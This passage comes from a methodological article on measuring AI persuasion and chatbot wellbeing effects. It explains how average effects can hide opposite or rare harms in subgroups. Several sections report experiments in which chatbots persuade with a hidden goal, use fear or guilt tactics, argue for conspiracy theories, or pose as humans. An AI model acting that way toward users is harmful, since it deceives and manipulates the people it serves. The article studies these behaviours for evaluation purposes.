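In the open conversation, the chatbot persuaded people in both directions, but there were more supporters of basic income to persuade. The unsigned average would therefore have shown a fall in support, which might have looked like evidence that the chatbot was biased against basic income. For the stealth chatbot, the unsigned average would have been almost exactly zero. The true effect was small, but a researcher could not have distinguished this average from one produced by a chatbot that moved people substantially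 in both directions.

Even the signed average hides a reversal between the camps. Opponents moved more than supporters under stealth persuasion, but supporters moved more in the open conversation, so they were not harder to persuade in general. A likelier explanation for the stealth result is that arguments for basic income were easier to work into the conversations than arguments against it. Basic income came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when the chatbot was instructed to argue for it, compared with 1.8 when it was instructed to argue against it. The arguments against basic income also often began by acknowledging its benefits. Velez and colleagues compared the camps only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall effects.

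The signed average cannot predict an election either. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 1 percentage point for a hypothetical vote, counting an opponent won over and a supporter lost as movement in the same direction. In a real vote, these two changes would cancel. A company trying to pass basic income would argue for it with everybody. We can't tell from the experiment how well that would work, because the chatbot never argued for basic income with people who already supported it. Researchers could instead choose the chatbot's side at random for each person, regardless of that person's initial view. They could then estimate how each argument affects supporters and opponents, and calculate all the averages from the same data.

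### Opposite effects in groups that nobody recorded

Researchers can easily separate the camps if they asked people about their views beforehand, but this is harder if they don't know the relevant groups. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) simulated a dating platform with 200 users. A language model played all of them, half as humans and half as bots posing as humans, and the platform had no information about which were which. The treatment added a success story about a couple to users' feeds, and the outcome was how many of four posts a user liked or replied to.

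The story raised engagement by 0.505 posts among the simulated humans and lowered it by 0.418 among the bots, so the average effect was only 0.043. All five standard methods that Overman and colleagues tried estimated an effect near zero, and four had the wrong sign in the final round. The simulation shows that an average can badly mislead a platform that cares only about its human users. It does not show that real bots would react this way, because the researchers had instructed the bots to be cynical and to find positive posts naive.

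Overman and colleagues recovered the human effect by using each user's estimated probability of being human. Their full method also accounts for how users influence one another, but the basic idea is close to Goodman's regression. Suppose the platform forms two groups, one about 80% human and the other about 20% human. With the effects above, the average effect would be about 0.32 in the first group and −0.23 in the second. Extending the line through these two points to a group that is 100% human gives 0.505. With a reasonably accurate classifier, the full method's estimates were off by an average of 0.037.

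In principle, a company that had never asked its users about their politics could do the same with predicted leanings. Its predictions would need to be right on average, and it would have to assume that supporters react the same way in mostly supportive groups as in mostly opposed ones. That assumption failed for white voters in North Carolina in 1968. Asking people for their view before the conversation starts is cheaper and more reliable.

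## How many people are moved the wrong way

Analysing supporters and opponents separately can reveal opposite effects in the two groups, but it can still miss them within each group. Even people who share every recorded trait may react differently to the same chatbot. No experiment can count exactly how many of them moved the wrong way, but for a yes-or-no outcome, simple arithmetic can give a range for the number.

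### From two percentages to a range

Suppose that 40% of people support a carbon tax without talking to an AI, and 44% support it after talking to an AI that argues for the tax. Suppose also that the experiment was large enough that we can ignore sampling error. The average effect is 4 percentage points.

Each person would either support or oppose the tax without the AI, and either support or oppose it with the AI, which makes four types of people. The AI moved people the wrong way if they would support the tax without it and oppose the tax with it. If their share is *h* percent, the four types must add up as follows:

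| Share of all people (%) | Support with the AI | Oppose with the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support without the AI | 40 − *h* | *h* | 40 |
| Oppose without the AI | 4 + *h* | 56 − *h* | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

We know the totals because random assignment makes each group a fair sample of everyone. But nobody was in both groups, so the experiment can't narrow down the four inner cells any further than the totals do. The AI won over 4 + *h* percent of people and lost *h* percent, so the average effect is 4 points whatever *h* is.

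We do know that no cell can be negative, so *h* must be between 0 and 40. If *h* is 0, the AI won over 4% of people and lost nobody. If *h* is 40, it turned every supporter into an opponent and won over 44% of people from the other side. In general, if a share p₀ hold the view without the AI and a share p₁ hold it with the AI, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share moved away from the view ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

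Statisticians call these limits the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*, and Duncan and Davis's limits for group totals use the same arithmetic. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) includes a proof that the bounds are *sharp* for yes-or-no outcomes, meaning that nobody can justify a narrower range from the two percentages alone, even by recruiting more participants.

Readers can't calculate the range from an odds ratio alone; they need both percentages. The odds ratio here is about 1.18, but a rise from 2% to 2.4% would give roughly the same figure, and in that case at most 2% of people could have moved away.

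### Narrowing the range

Information recorded before the experiment can narrow the range. Suppose that half the participants leaned against the tax beforehand and half leaned towards it. We can apply the formula to each half and average the results:

| | Support without the AI | Support with the AI | Lowest share moved away | Highest share moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned against | 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
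| Leaned towards | 70% | 68% | 2% | 32% |
| Average of the two halves | 40% | 44% | 1% | 21% |
| Everyone, without the split | 40% | 44% | 0% | 40% |

The lower limit is now above zero because support fell by 2 points among people who leaned towards the tax, so the AI must have turned at least 2% of them against it. The upper limit falls by almost half. Few people who leaned against the tax would have supported it without talking to the AI, so there were few it could have turned against the tax. Among the half who leaned towards the tax, only 32% opposed it after talking to the AI, so the AI cannot have turned more than 32% of them against it.

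In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that averaging the limits in this way gives the narrowest range that the recorded information allows. He calls the share of people moved the wrong way the *fraction negatively affected*. An experiment can determine it exactly only in extreme cases, such as when the recorded traits perfectly predict what everyone would answer without the AI. An evaluator should therefore record whatever best predicts people's answers, such as their earlier answer to the same question.

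If people are split into many small groups, some groups will by chance appear to have moved backwards, and adding up their apparent losses would make the lower limit too high. Kallus's method avoids this by using one part of the sample to guess which kinds of people the treatment harms on average, and another part to estimate the effect on them. If the guess is poor, the lower limit will be too low but still valid.

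Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving them from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero when the calculation used no personal information, but rose above zero when it included information recorded beforehand, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people must therefore have failed to find work within six months because of a change that helped on average.

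The method cannot identify those people. It assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, and that either assignment was random or the recorded traits account for who received which treatment. The range applies only to the population studied, so an experiment on adults provides little evidence about how many adolescents a chatbot would harm.

We can narrow the range further by assuming, as Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, that people's answers with and without the treatment are not negatively correlated. In our example, this means that people who would support the tax without the AI are no less likely than others to support it with the AI. The upper limit is then p₀(1 − p₁), which is 0.40 × 0.56, or 22.4%. Making the same assumption within each half of the sample lowers the limit to 15.2%. The assumption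 is plausible for most persuasion, but it could fail for a very persuasive chatbot that argued against each person's existing view.

Wu and colleagues also show that if the correlation is assumed to stay below some maximum, the lower limit can be above zero even when the treatment helps on average. With a correlation of at most 0.8, for example, at least 3% of people in the unsplit sample would have moved away from the tax. But correlations can be low simply because people answer inconsistently, so this result should be interpreted carefully.

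Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of saying they support the tax without the AI and a 44% chance with it, and the two answers are independent. Then 22.4% of people would say yes without the AI and no with it, even though the AI made everyone more likely to say yes. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proves that the basic limits still hold when outcomes are partly random in this way. However, "moved away" now includes people whose answers differ only by chance.

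The lower limit still applies to real effects. If support in a group falls by 2 points, the AI must have made at least 2% of its members less likely to support the tax. The upper limit does not apply, because an AI could make nearly everyone slightly less likely to support the tax and a few people much more likely.

### Outcomes on a scale

Most experiments on AI influence use a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Kallus extends the limits to scales by comparing the two groups at every possible cut-off. If 30% of people rate their support below 50 with the AI and only 25% do without it, then the AI must have moved at least 5% of people down.

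In Population B, described earlier, the AI moves the people at 45 to 55 and the people at 55 to 45. The distribution of answers is the same in both conditions, so it shows only that between 0% and 50% of people moved down, when in fact 50% did.

The ranges from real experiments can be just as wide. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a trial of a stroke treatment. Patients who received it did better at every cut-off on the outcome scale, yet the share it did not harm could be from 37.8% to 100%. The lower figure rises to 51.2% if patients who would do well without the treatment also tend to do well with it, but nobody can test whether that is true.

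Stronger assumptions can give an exact answer, but that answer may be wrong. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports an experiment on requiring pawnshop customers to repay their loans in regular instalments. The rule would have made at most 72% of borrowers worse off, so at least 28% would have gained. About 90% would have gained under *rank invariance*, the assumption that the rule would not change the order of borrowers from lowest to highest cost. An evaluator who reported only the 90% would be relying heavily on this assumption.

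### Testing whether effects vary

Researchers can also test whether an AI affects everyone equally. If it adds the same number of points to everybody's rating, ratings will be equally spread out in the groups with and without the AI. A difference in variance between the groups is therefore evidence that the effect varies from person to person.

Equal variances don't show that effects are equal, however. The variances are related by

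variance with the AI = variance without it + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance of the effects with the answers without the AI

In population B, the variance without the AI is 25 and the variance of the effects is 100. The covariance is −50 because the answers that rise are those that would have been low without the AI. The variance with the AI is therefore 25 + 100 − (2 × 50) = 25. If we know only that the standard deviation is 5 both with and without the AI, we can conclude only that the standard deviation of the effects is between 0 and 10.

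Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, developed a test that compares the whole shape of the two distributions. The usual test for equal variances assumes that answers follow a bell curve, and it is unreliable when they don't. Ding and colleagues' test needs only random assignment and no influence between participants. It works as follows:

1. Assume that everyone has the same effect, say 3 points, and use this to fill in each person's missing answer.
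2. Shift one group's answers by 3 points and measure the largest remaining gap between the two distributions.
3. Randomly reassign people to the two groups many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.
4. Repeat this for every plausible value of the common effect, and keep the largest p-value, with a small correction.

A low p-value means that the effect was not the same for everyone. The test gave p = 0.033 for the vocabulary scores of 3,586 children in an experiment on Head Start, a US preschool programme. Ding and colleagues got p = 0.003 after adjusting for the children's characteristics and letting the effect differ by age, first language and earlier ability. The programme's effects therefore varied in ways that those three factors could not explain.

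The test cannot show which people were affected differently, or whether anyone was harmed. An AI that moved half its users up by 1 point and the other half up by 9 could fail the test without moving anyone backwards. The result also depends on the scale. For example, a training programme that raises everyone's pay by $1,000 has a constant effect in dollars but not in percentages, and there is no obvious right scale for opinions.

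Small experiments will usually miss moderate variation in effects. In Ding and colleagues' simulations with bell-shaped outcomes, the standard deviation of effects was 0.2 times the spread of untreated outcomes. The test detected this variation in 25% of experiments with 400 people and 52% of experiments with 800. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes related methods that don't assume equal effects, including tests of whether every individual effect is below some limit.

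### Why a before-and-after change is not an individual effect

Asking people for their view before and after the conversation doesn't reliably show how many moved backwards, because people's answers are inconsistent. Suppose each answer is a person's stable view plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two answers includes the noise from both, so its standard deviation is √(25 + 25), or about 7 points. If an AI raised everybody's view by exactly 3 points, about a third of people would still appear to have moved down.

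This noise also causes *regression to the mean*, in which unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. People who give an extreme answer are more likely than others to have had noise push them in that direction, and the same noise is unlikely to recur. If stable views average 50 and have a standard deviation of 10, they account for 80% of the variance in answers (100 out of 125). Someone who first answers 70 will then answer 66 on average, and someone who first answers 30 will answer 34. An evaluator without a control group could easily conclude that the AI had made people more moderate.

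Users' views also drift for reasons unrelated to the AI. A control group shows the average drift, but not how much a particular user's view would have changed without the AI. If a user's support falls by 6 points while the control group's falls by 2 on average, the AI did not necessarily lower that user's support by 4 points.

Before-and-after changes are still useful for comparing groups. With the same noise, changes in the control group would have a variance of 50. If the AI moved half its users up 10 points and half down 10, as in population B, changes among its users would have a variance of about 150, revealing the opposite effects that the final answers hid. The extra variance of 100 implies that the effects have a standard deviation of 10, if they are unrelated to the noise and to other changes in people's views. An AI that only made people answer more erratically would also increase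 the variance.

Without a control group, even the average effect depends on strong assumptions. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) consider patients who have a heart recording before and after treatment. An AI predicts their later health from each recording. Estimating the average treatment effect from the change in these predictions requires six assumptions. One is that the first recording is enough to predict what would have happened without treatment. Another is that the recordings capture the treatment's entire effect on later health, which nobody can check without observing that health.

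### Repeated trials on the same person

Observing the same person several times in both conditions gives a better estimate of an individual effect. In a *crossover trial*, everyone experiences both conditions, usually in random order. A *single-person trial* switches one person back and forth many times. The average difference between conditions estimates that person's effect.

Crossing over once is not enough, because a single difference contains as much noise as a before-and-after change. With the same 5-point noise, the 95% margin of error on a person's effect shrinks from about ±14 points after one pair of periods to ±5 after eight pairs and ±2 after fifty. A researcher could also check whether people who respond strongly in the early pairs do so in later ones. If they don't, most of the apparent differences between people are probably noise.

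In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, each person made only three or four decisions per condition, which is far too few to tell how a given person responds. The averages are more precise, though, because everyone experienced every condition.

These designs work best when the effect disappears as soon as the AI is gone. A company could use one to find out whether a particular employee works faster with a coding assistant, although the employee may learn something from it. They work badly for persuasion, because the arguments can't be taken back. Suppose a person's support for a policy is 50, the AI raises it by 10, and half of this gain remains in the next period. If the period without the AI comes first, the ratings are 50 and 60, and the difference is correct. If the AI comes first, the ratings are 60 and 55, and the effect appears to be only 5, or zero if the person stays fully persuaded.

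The usual remedy for this *carry-over* is a waiting period between conditions. In a draft of his book on political persuasion, *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) finds that a third to a half of the average effect remains after ten days. In the only study that also measured opinions after 30 days, the effect had not faded any further. If part of the effect is permanent, a waiting period of any length will leave some carry-over.

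Researchers could instead use a new topic in each period and choose at random which topics each person discusses with the AI. This would show how persuadable the person is across such topics, but not how the AI changed their view on any one of them. The design would also fail if a conversation about one topic affected opinions on the next.

### Persuasion in parallel

The best argument against worrying about hidden opposite effects is that political messages seldom seem to backfire. Coppock claims that an argument moves opposing groups "in the same direction and by about the same amount", even when they strongly disagree initially. The typical effect is about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A weaker version of the claim is that there is no *backlash*, meaning that information does not persuade one group while pushing another away. Coppock found no backlash in any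 of the book's many experiments, and cites a separate project that found none in tests of more than fifty corrections of false claims.

In one experiment, people read an article by a Republican senator in favour of a flat tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among participants recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Average support rose in all four groups, but about twice as much among online Republicans as among online Democrats. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asks whether such unequal shifts should count as parallel, since they can widen the gap between the parties.

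This evidence makes the upper end of the range in the carbon tax example very hard to believe. To move 40% of people away from the tax, the AI would have had to turn every initial supporter against it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that ordinary arguments do that. The remaining question is whether anyone moved away at all. If nobody did, exactly 4% of people changed their answer, all of them towards the tax.

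Group averages can disprove this assumption but cannot confirm it. The 2-point fall among people who leaned towards the tax disproved it. But suppose the two halves had moved in parallel, with support rising from 10% to 14% in one and from 70% to 74% in the other. The AI could still have moved up to 10% of the first half and up to 26% of the second half away, or up to 18% of people overall. Similarly, in the flat tax results, an average rise of 0.54 among Democrats could mean that 77% of them moved up a point and 23% moved down a point.

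Coppock has described the thesis of *Persuasion in Parallel* more cautiously over time. In a draft of the book, Coppock (2019) wrote that "everyone responds" in the same direction, but in the 2021 draft he referred to people from different groups. The wording in the summary of the published book (Coppock, 2022) is "most everyone". The experiments support the claim about groups much more directly than either claim about individuals.

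Tests for varying effects provide some further support. Coppock applied Ding and colleagues' test to a set of survey experiments and rejected equal effects in only a small minority of comparisons. But Coppock's *Errata* to that article lowers the figures for how often the test would detect variation. With 500 people per group, it would detect effects with a standard deviation of 0.2 about 61% of the time, rather than 80%, and 0.1 only 15% of the time, rather than 60%. If a message moved 80% of people forward by 0.15 standard deviations and 20% backwards by 0.10, the average effect would be 0.10, which is typical of Coppock's experiments. The standard deviation of the effects would also be 0.10, so the test would probably miss the variation. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a blog post replying to a claim that varying effects are rare, points out that all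 effects vary and the question is by how much.

The thesis also excludes *group cues*, which are signals about who supports a policy. In a 2019 draft, Coppock imagines a progressive whose support for a border wall falls from 2 to 1 out of 100 after an argument with a conservative uncle, because the wall now seems even more tied to people the progressive dislikes. A chatbot that mentions which politicians back a policy could have the same effect on some users.

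Unlike newspaper articles, chatbots can say different things to different people. Andrew Little, another of the critics, points out that people who see different information may grow further apart even if they all respond to information in the same way. A chatbot that gave supporters of gun control arguments for it and opponents arguments against it could therefore polarise its users without any backlash. We can reasonably expect few people to move backwards when a chatbot makes the same factual case to everyone, but an evaluator should still report the range instead of assuming the number is zero.

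## Effects on subgroups and on small groups of vulnerable users

An AI that affects hardly anyone in the opposite direction from the average may still affect some groups much more than others. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are adolescents and half are adults, and the chatbot raises reliance by 0.125 standard deviations among adolescents but only 0.075 among adults. The average effect is 0.1, and the difference between the groups is 0.05. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction effect* because the size of the chatbot's effect depends on age.

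### Why interactions are hard to detect

Suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them use the chatbot, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The estimated average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each. An average of n people has a variance of 1/n, so

variance of the average effect = 1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2) = 4/N

Its square root, 2/√N, is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. To estimate the interaction, researchers calculate the effect separately for N/2 adolescents and N/2 adults. Each of these estimates has a variance of 8/N, and subtracting one from the other adds the variances:

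variance of the interaction = 8/N + 8/N = 16/N

The standard error of the interaction is 4/√N, twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up for this takes 16 times as many people. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, researchers need an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. That requires 3,136 people for an average effect of 0.1 and 50,176 for an interaction of 0.05. If adolescents were only a tenth of the sample, detecting the interaction would take about 139,000 people.

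With 3,136 people, the chance of detecting the interaction is only about 11%. An estimate would have to be at least 0.14 to be significant, so any significant result would be nearly three times the true value or more. (Hierarchical models reduce this exaggeration by pulling noisy subgroup estimates towards the overall average.)

Large interactions are easier to detect. In the gun control example, supporters and opponents moved 0.2 standard deviations in opposite directions, so the interaction was 0.4 standard deviations, and 784 people would be enough to detect it. Opposite effects that cancel out completely in the average can therefore be easier to detect than a moderate difference between groups, as long as the evaluator recorded the trait that separates the groups.

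Researchers who test many traits will also find some differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent tests and no real interactions, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests guards against this, but nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a real interaction.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant interaction as evidence that the effects are equal. In the experiment with 3,136 people, an estimated interaction of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.14. That would still be consistent with an effect of 0.17 in one group and 0.03 in the other, a more than fivefold difference.

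Comparing subgroups' significance levels is also a mistake. If the effect is 0.20 among women and 0.10 among men, each with a standard error of 0.08, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.11, which chance could easily produce.

### Manipulation in three domains and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues compared how Gemini 3 Pro affected people across different topics and countries. Participants discussed a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two made-up health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting one option, and the rest talked to a model that was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

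The table shows how often beliefs grew stronger among people who started neutral or on the favoured side. An appendix to the paper sets a stricter threshold than the main text, counting only people who moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

| Share whose belief grew stronger | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
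|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| All three together | 40% | 49% | 55% |

In health, the AI with a hidden goal was less persuasive than the cards (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests). An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it was more persuasive. The health result does not mean that the AI pushed people away from the supplement it was promoting, because the cards were promoting a supplement too.

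When people talked to the AI told to manipulate, their beliefs grew stronger more often in health than in finance. The odds ratios for this AI still make finance look like the area where people are easiest to manipulate, at 4.76 compared with 1.46 in public policy and 1.04 in health. The finance ratio is so high largely because the cards there had so little effect.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards looked like reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The model's safety training may also have made it worse at discussing health. On a five-point scale, people who talked to the AI when it had only a hidden goal rated its knowledge at 2.78 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy. We therefore can't tell from these results whether people are more open to manipulation about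 money than about health.

A more basic problem is that the comparison between countries doesn't isolate the AI's effect. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, and in 5 of 12 between the UK and the US. Participants in India, for example, were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments, although their beliefs grew stronger less often. But these tests combined everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards. Suppose that beliefs grow stronger in 60% of Americans who talk to the AI and 50% of those who read the cards, and that the figures in India are 40% and 30%. The countries would differ by 20 points even though the AI's effect was 10 points in both.

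To show that the AI's effect differs between countries, researchers would have to test the interaction between AI and country. In health, each condition had roughly 140 people in India and 200 in the US for each measure of belief. With groups of that size, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the AI's effects in the two countries only if it were about 22 percentage points or more. The policies, funds and payments also differed between countries, so even a significant interaction might not be due to differences between the participants.

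### Searching for susceptible people with causal forests

Testing one trait at a time can miss combinations, such as young people who trust AI and seldom use it. A *causal forest* is a machine-learning method that searches many traits together. It works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random part of the sample and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, try the recorded traits and possible cut-offs, and split people where the treatment's effect differs most between the two sides. Keep splitting each side until the groups are small. The result is a *tree*.
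3. Sort the second half of the people into the same groups, and use only their answers to estimate the effect in each group. A group that looked unusual by chance in the first half will probably look more ordinary in the second.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with different random parts of the sample, and with a random selection of traits available at each split.
5. To estimate the effect for one kind of person, find the participants who often land in the same groups as that person. Compare the treated and untreated among them, giving more weight to those who match more often.

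The result is a *conditional average treatment effect*, the average effect on a subgroup of people who share many traits, so it can still hide opposite effects among them.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), used causal forests to explore who was most persuadable in experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference from 0 to 100. In each country, average ratings differed by about 10 points depending on which candidate the AI supported. According to the supplement, trust in AI mattered most of the 19 traits examined in Canada, and the effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age mattered most, and the effects were smaller among older people.

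Lin and colleagues estimated these patterns on people kept out of the training data, which is a good safeguard. But they describe the analysis as exploratory, and they ranked traits by how often the trees split on them, which doesn't test whether one trait matters more than another. The main Canadian condition had only 766 people, so the results could differ because of a real difference between the countries or just noise.

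The same supplement contains an apparent case of opposite effects. Among supporters of Mark Carney in Canada who talked to an AI that favoured him, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points for those who had started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points for those who had started at 100%. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar fall in Poland to regression to the mean, which could also explain this one.

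*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people differ in susceptibility. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. These average changes are similar in size, but 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

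Costello and colleagues then used a causal forest on all four experiments to estimate a *swing* for each kind of person, meaning the average change in belief when the AI argued for the theory minus the average change when it argued against. The swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. It was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust in AI, and smaller among frequent AI users. Age, race, religiosity and political views had no reliable association with the swing, so splitting the sample by age or party would have missed most of the difference.

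These experiments had no control group, so the swing can't show whether an argument backfired. Suppose one kind of person moves up 15 points when the AI argues for the theory and down 15 when it argues against it. Another kind moves up 35 points when the AI argues for the theory and up 5 when it argues against it. Both have a swing of 30 points, but the AI's argument against the theory backfired with the second kind.

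The forest analysis also excluded conversations in which the AI didn't argue for its assigned side. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, argued for the conspiracy only 21% of the time when told to. The people in the remaining conversations may therefore differ between the two conditions, even though participants were randomly assigned. Trust in AI predicts whose beliefs will shift, but this does not show that increasing someone's trust would make them easier to persuade.

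### Chatbots and wellbeing

Many people worry that chatbots harm the wellbeing of their most vulnerable users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on topics of their own choice).

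After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. Participants who used the chatbot more, whichever condition they were assigned to, ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

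The result about heavy use is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. A person going through a lonely month might talk to it more. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites "longitudinal experimental work" for a similar link, but an experiment would show that the link is causal only if it randomised the amount of use.

Even the comparison between voice and text is not fully randomised, because the researchers adjusted for time spent. People used the text version for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the engaging voice for 6.2. The adjustment compares people with equal use, but those people may differ in other ways depending on which version they used. For example, if an engaging voice mainly attracts lonely people to longer conversations, its heavy users will be lonelier than heavy users of text even if the voice doesn't make anyone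 lonelier.

Fang and colleagues also looked for traits linked to worse outcomes. People with a strong tendency towards attachment ended up lonelier, and people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on the chatbot. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these traits might predict the same outcomes in people who don't use one. The effects of the randomised conditions did differ with earlier dependence. Among people who were already dependent, those assigned the engaging voice were later less dependent than those assigned text. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the voice could already have affected it.

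Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control group. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships, but this is a correlation.

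The researchers then compared 31 vulnerable Replika users with 47 others, having sorted them by mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The vulnerable group did not report a significantly greater impact on their social lives (p = 0.40). With groups this small, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.65 standard deviations or larger. The measure also ignored direction, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" counted as equally large impacts. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable user and helped everyone else by the same amount, this comparison would have shown no difference.

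Research from 2026 has not settled the question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts less interaction with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study followed Character.AI users for about a year but did not assign anyone to use the chatbot. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, concludes that the same system can intensify people's existing emotions, with good or bad outcomes. Interviews can't show how common this is or whether the AI caused it.

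Experimental evidence also suggests benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot improved more than students without one. It also describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, but the people who texted another person had brief face-to-face contact beforehand, which may have helped them.

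### A rare harm inside a positive average

Suppose that a chatbot improves the wellbeing of 98% of its users by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers that of the other 2% by a full standard deviation. The average effect is

0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.049 − 0.020 = +0.029

A chatbot could leave 20,000 of a million users seriously worse off even though an accurate estimate of its average effect showed a small benefit. These numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern that an evaluation might not detect. No study has shown that a chatbot has this pattern of effects.

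Splitting the sample by demographics probably wouldn't help. The average effect in a subgroup is negative only if the chatbot harms more than about 4.8% of its members. How easily researchers can detect the difference between subgroups depends on how well the trait they use identifies the people at risk:

| Trait used to split the sample | Average effect in the higher-risk group | Average effect in everyone else | People needed |
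|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, if the harm is equally common in men and women | 0.029 | 0.029 | No difference to detect |
| Being under 25 (20% of users, 4% of whom are harmed) | 0.008 | 0.034 | 284,000 |
| A questionnaire that flags 10% of users, including four-fifths of those harmed | −0.118 | 0.045 | 13,000 |
| A perfect test for the vulnerable 2% | −1.000 | 0.050 | 1,450 |

The last column gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, calculated as before. A causal forest has the same limitation, because it can only split on traits that researchers recorded. If researchers could identify vulnerable people perfectly and made them half of the sample, about 115 people would be enough. However, researchers would find it hard to justify exposing people to a harm they expected.

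Counting people with very low wellbeing at the end might not reveal the harm either. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, about 2.28% of people without the chatbot would be more than two standard deviations below average. With the chatbot, the figure would rise only to 2.30%, because the small benefit to everyone else would keep some people above that cutoff.

It would help to measure everyone before and after with a reliable questionnaire, and then count large falls in score. Suppose that, without the chatbot, the changes in people's scores had a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the scores themselves. Scores would then fall by at least one full standard deviation in about 0.6% of people without the chatbot and 1.4% of those with it. Around 5,000 people would be enough to detect this difference, even if the researchers did not know who was vulnerable.

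An average can also hide rare benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These are self-reports without a comparison group. An effect like this would matter enormously to a few people but barely change an average.

None of these methods can detect harm to people who aren't in the data. The experiments by Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who firmly believed the conspiracy theory. Guingrich and Graziano recruited adults from a research website and told them they might have to leave the study if they missed too many days. Most participants in the ChatGPT trial had never used a companion chatbot and used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day.

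Emotional use of chatbots seems to be concentrated among a small number of people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. A sample of typical users would contain very few people like this.

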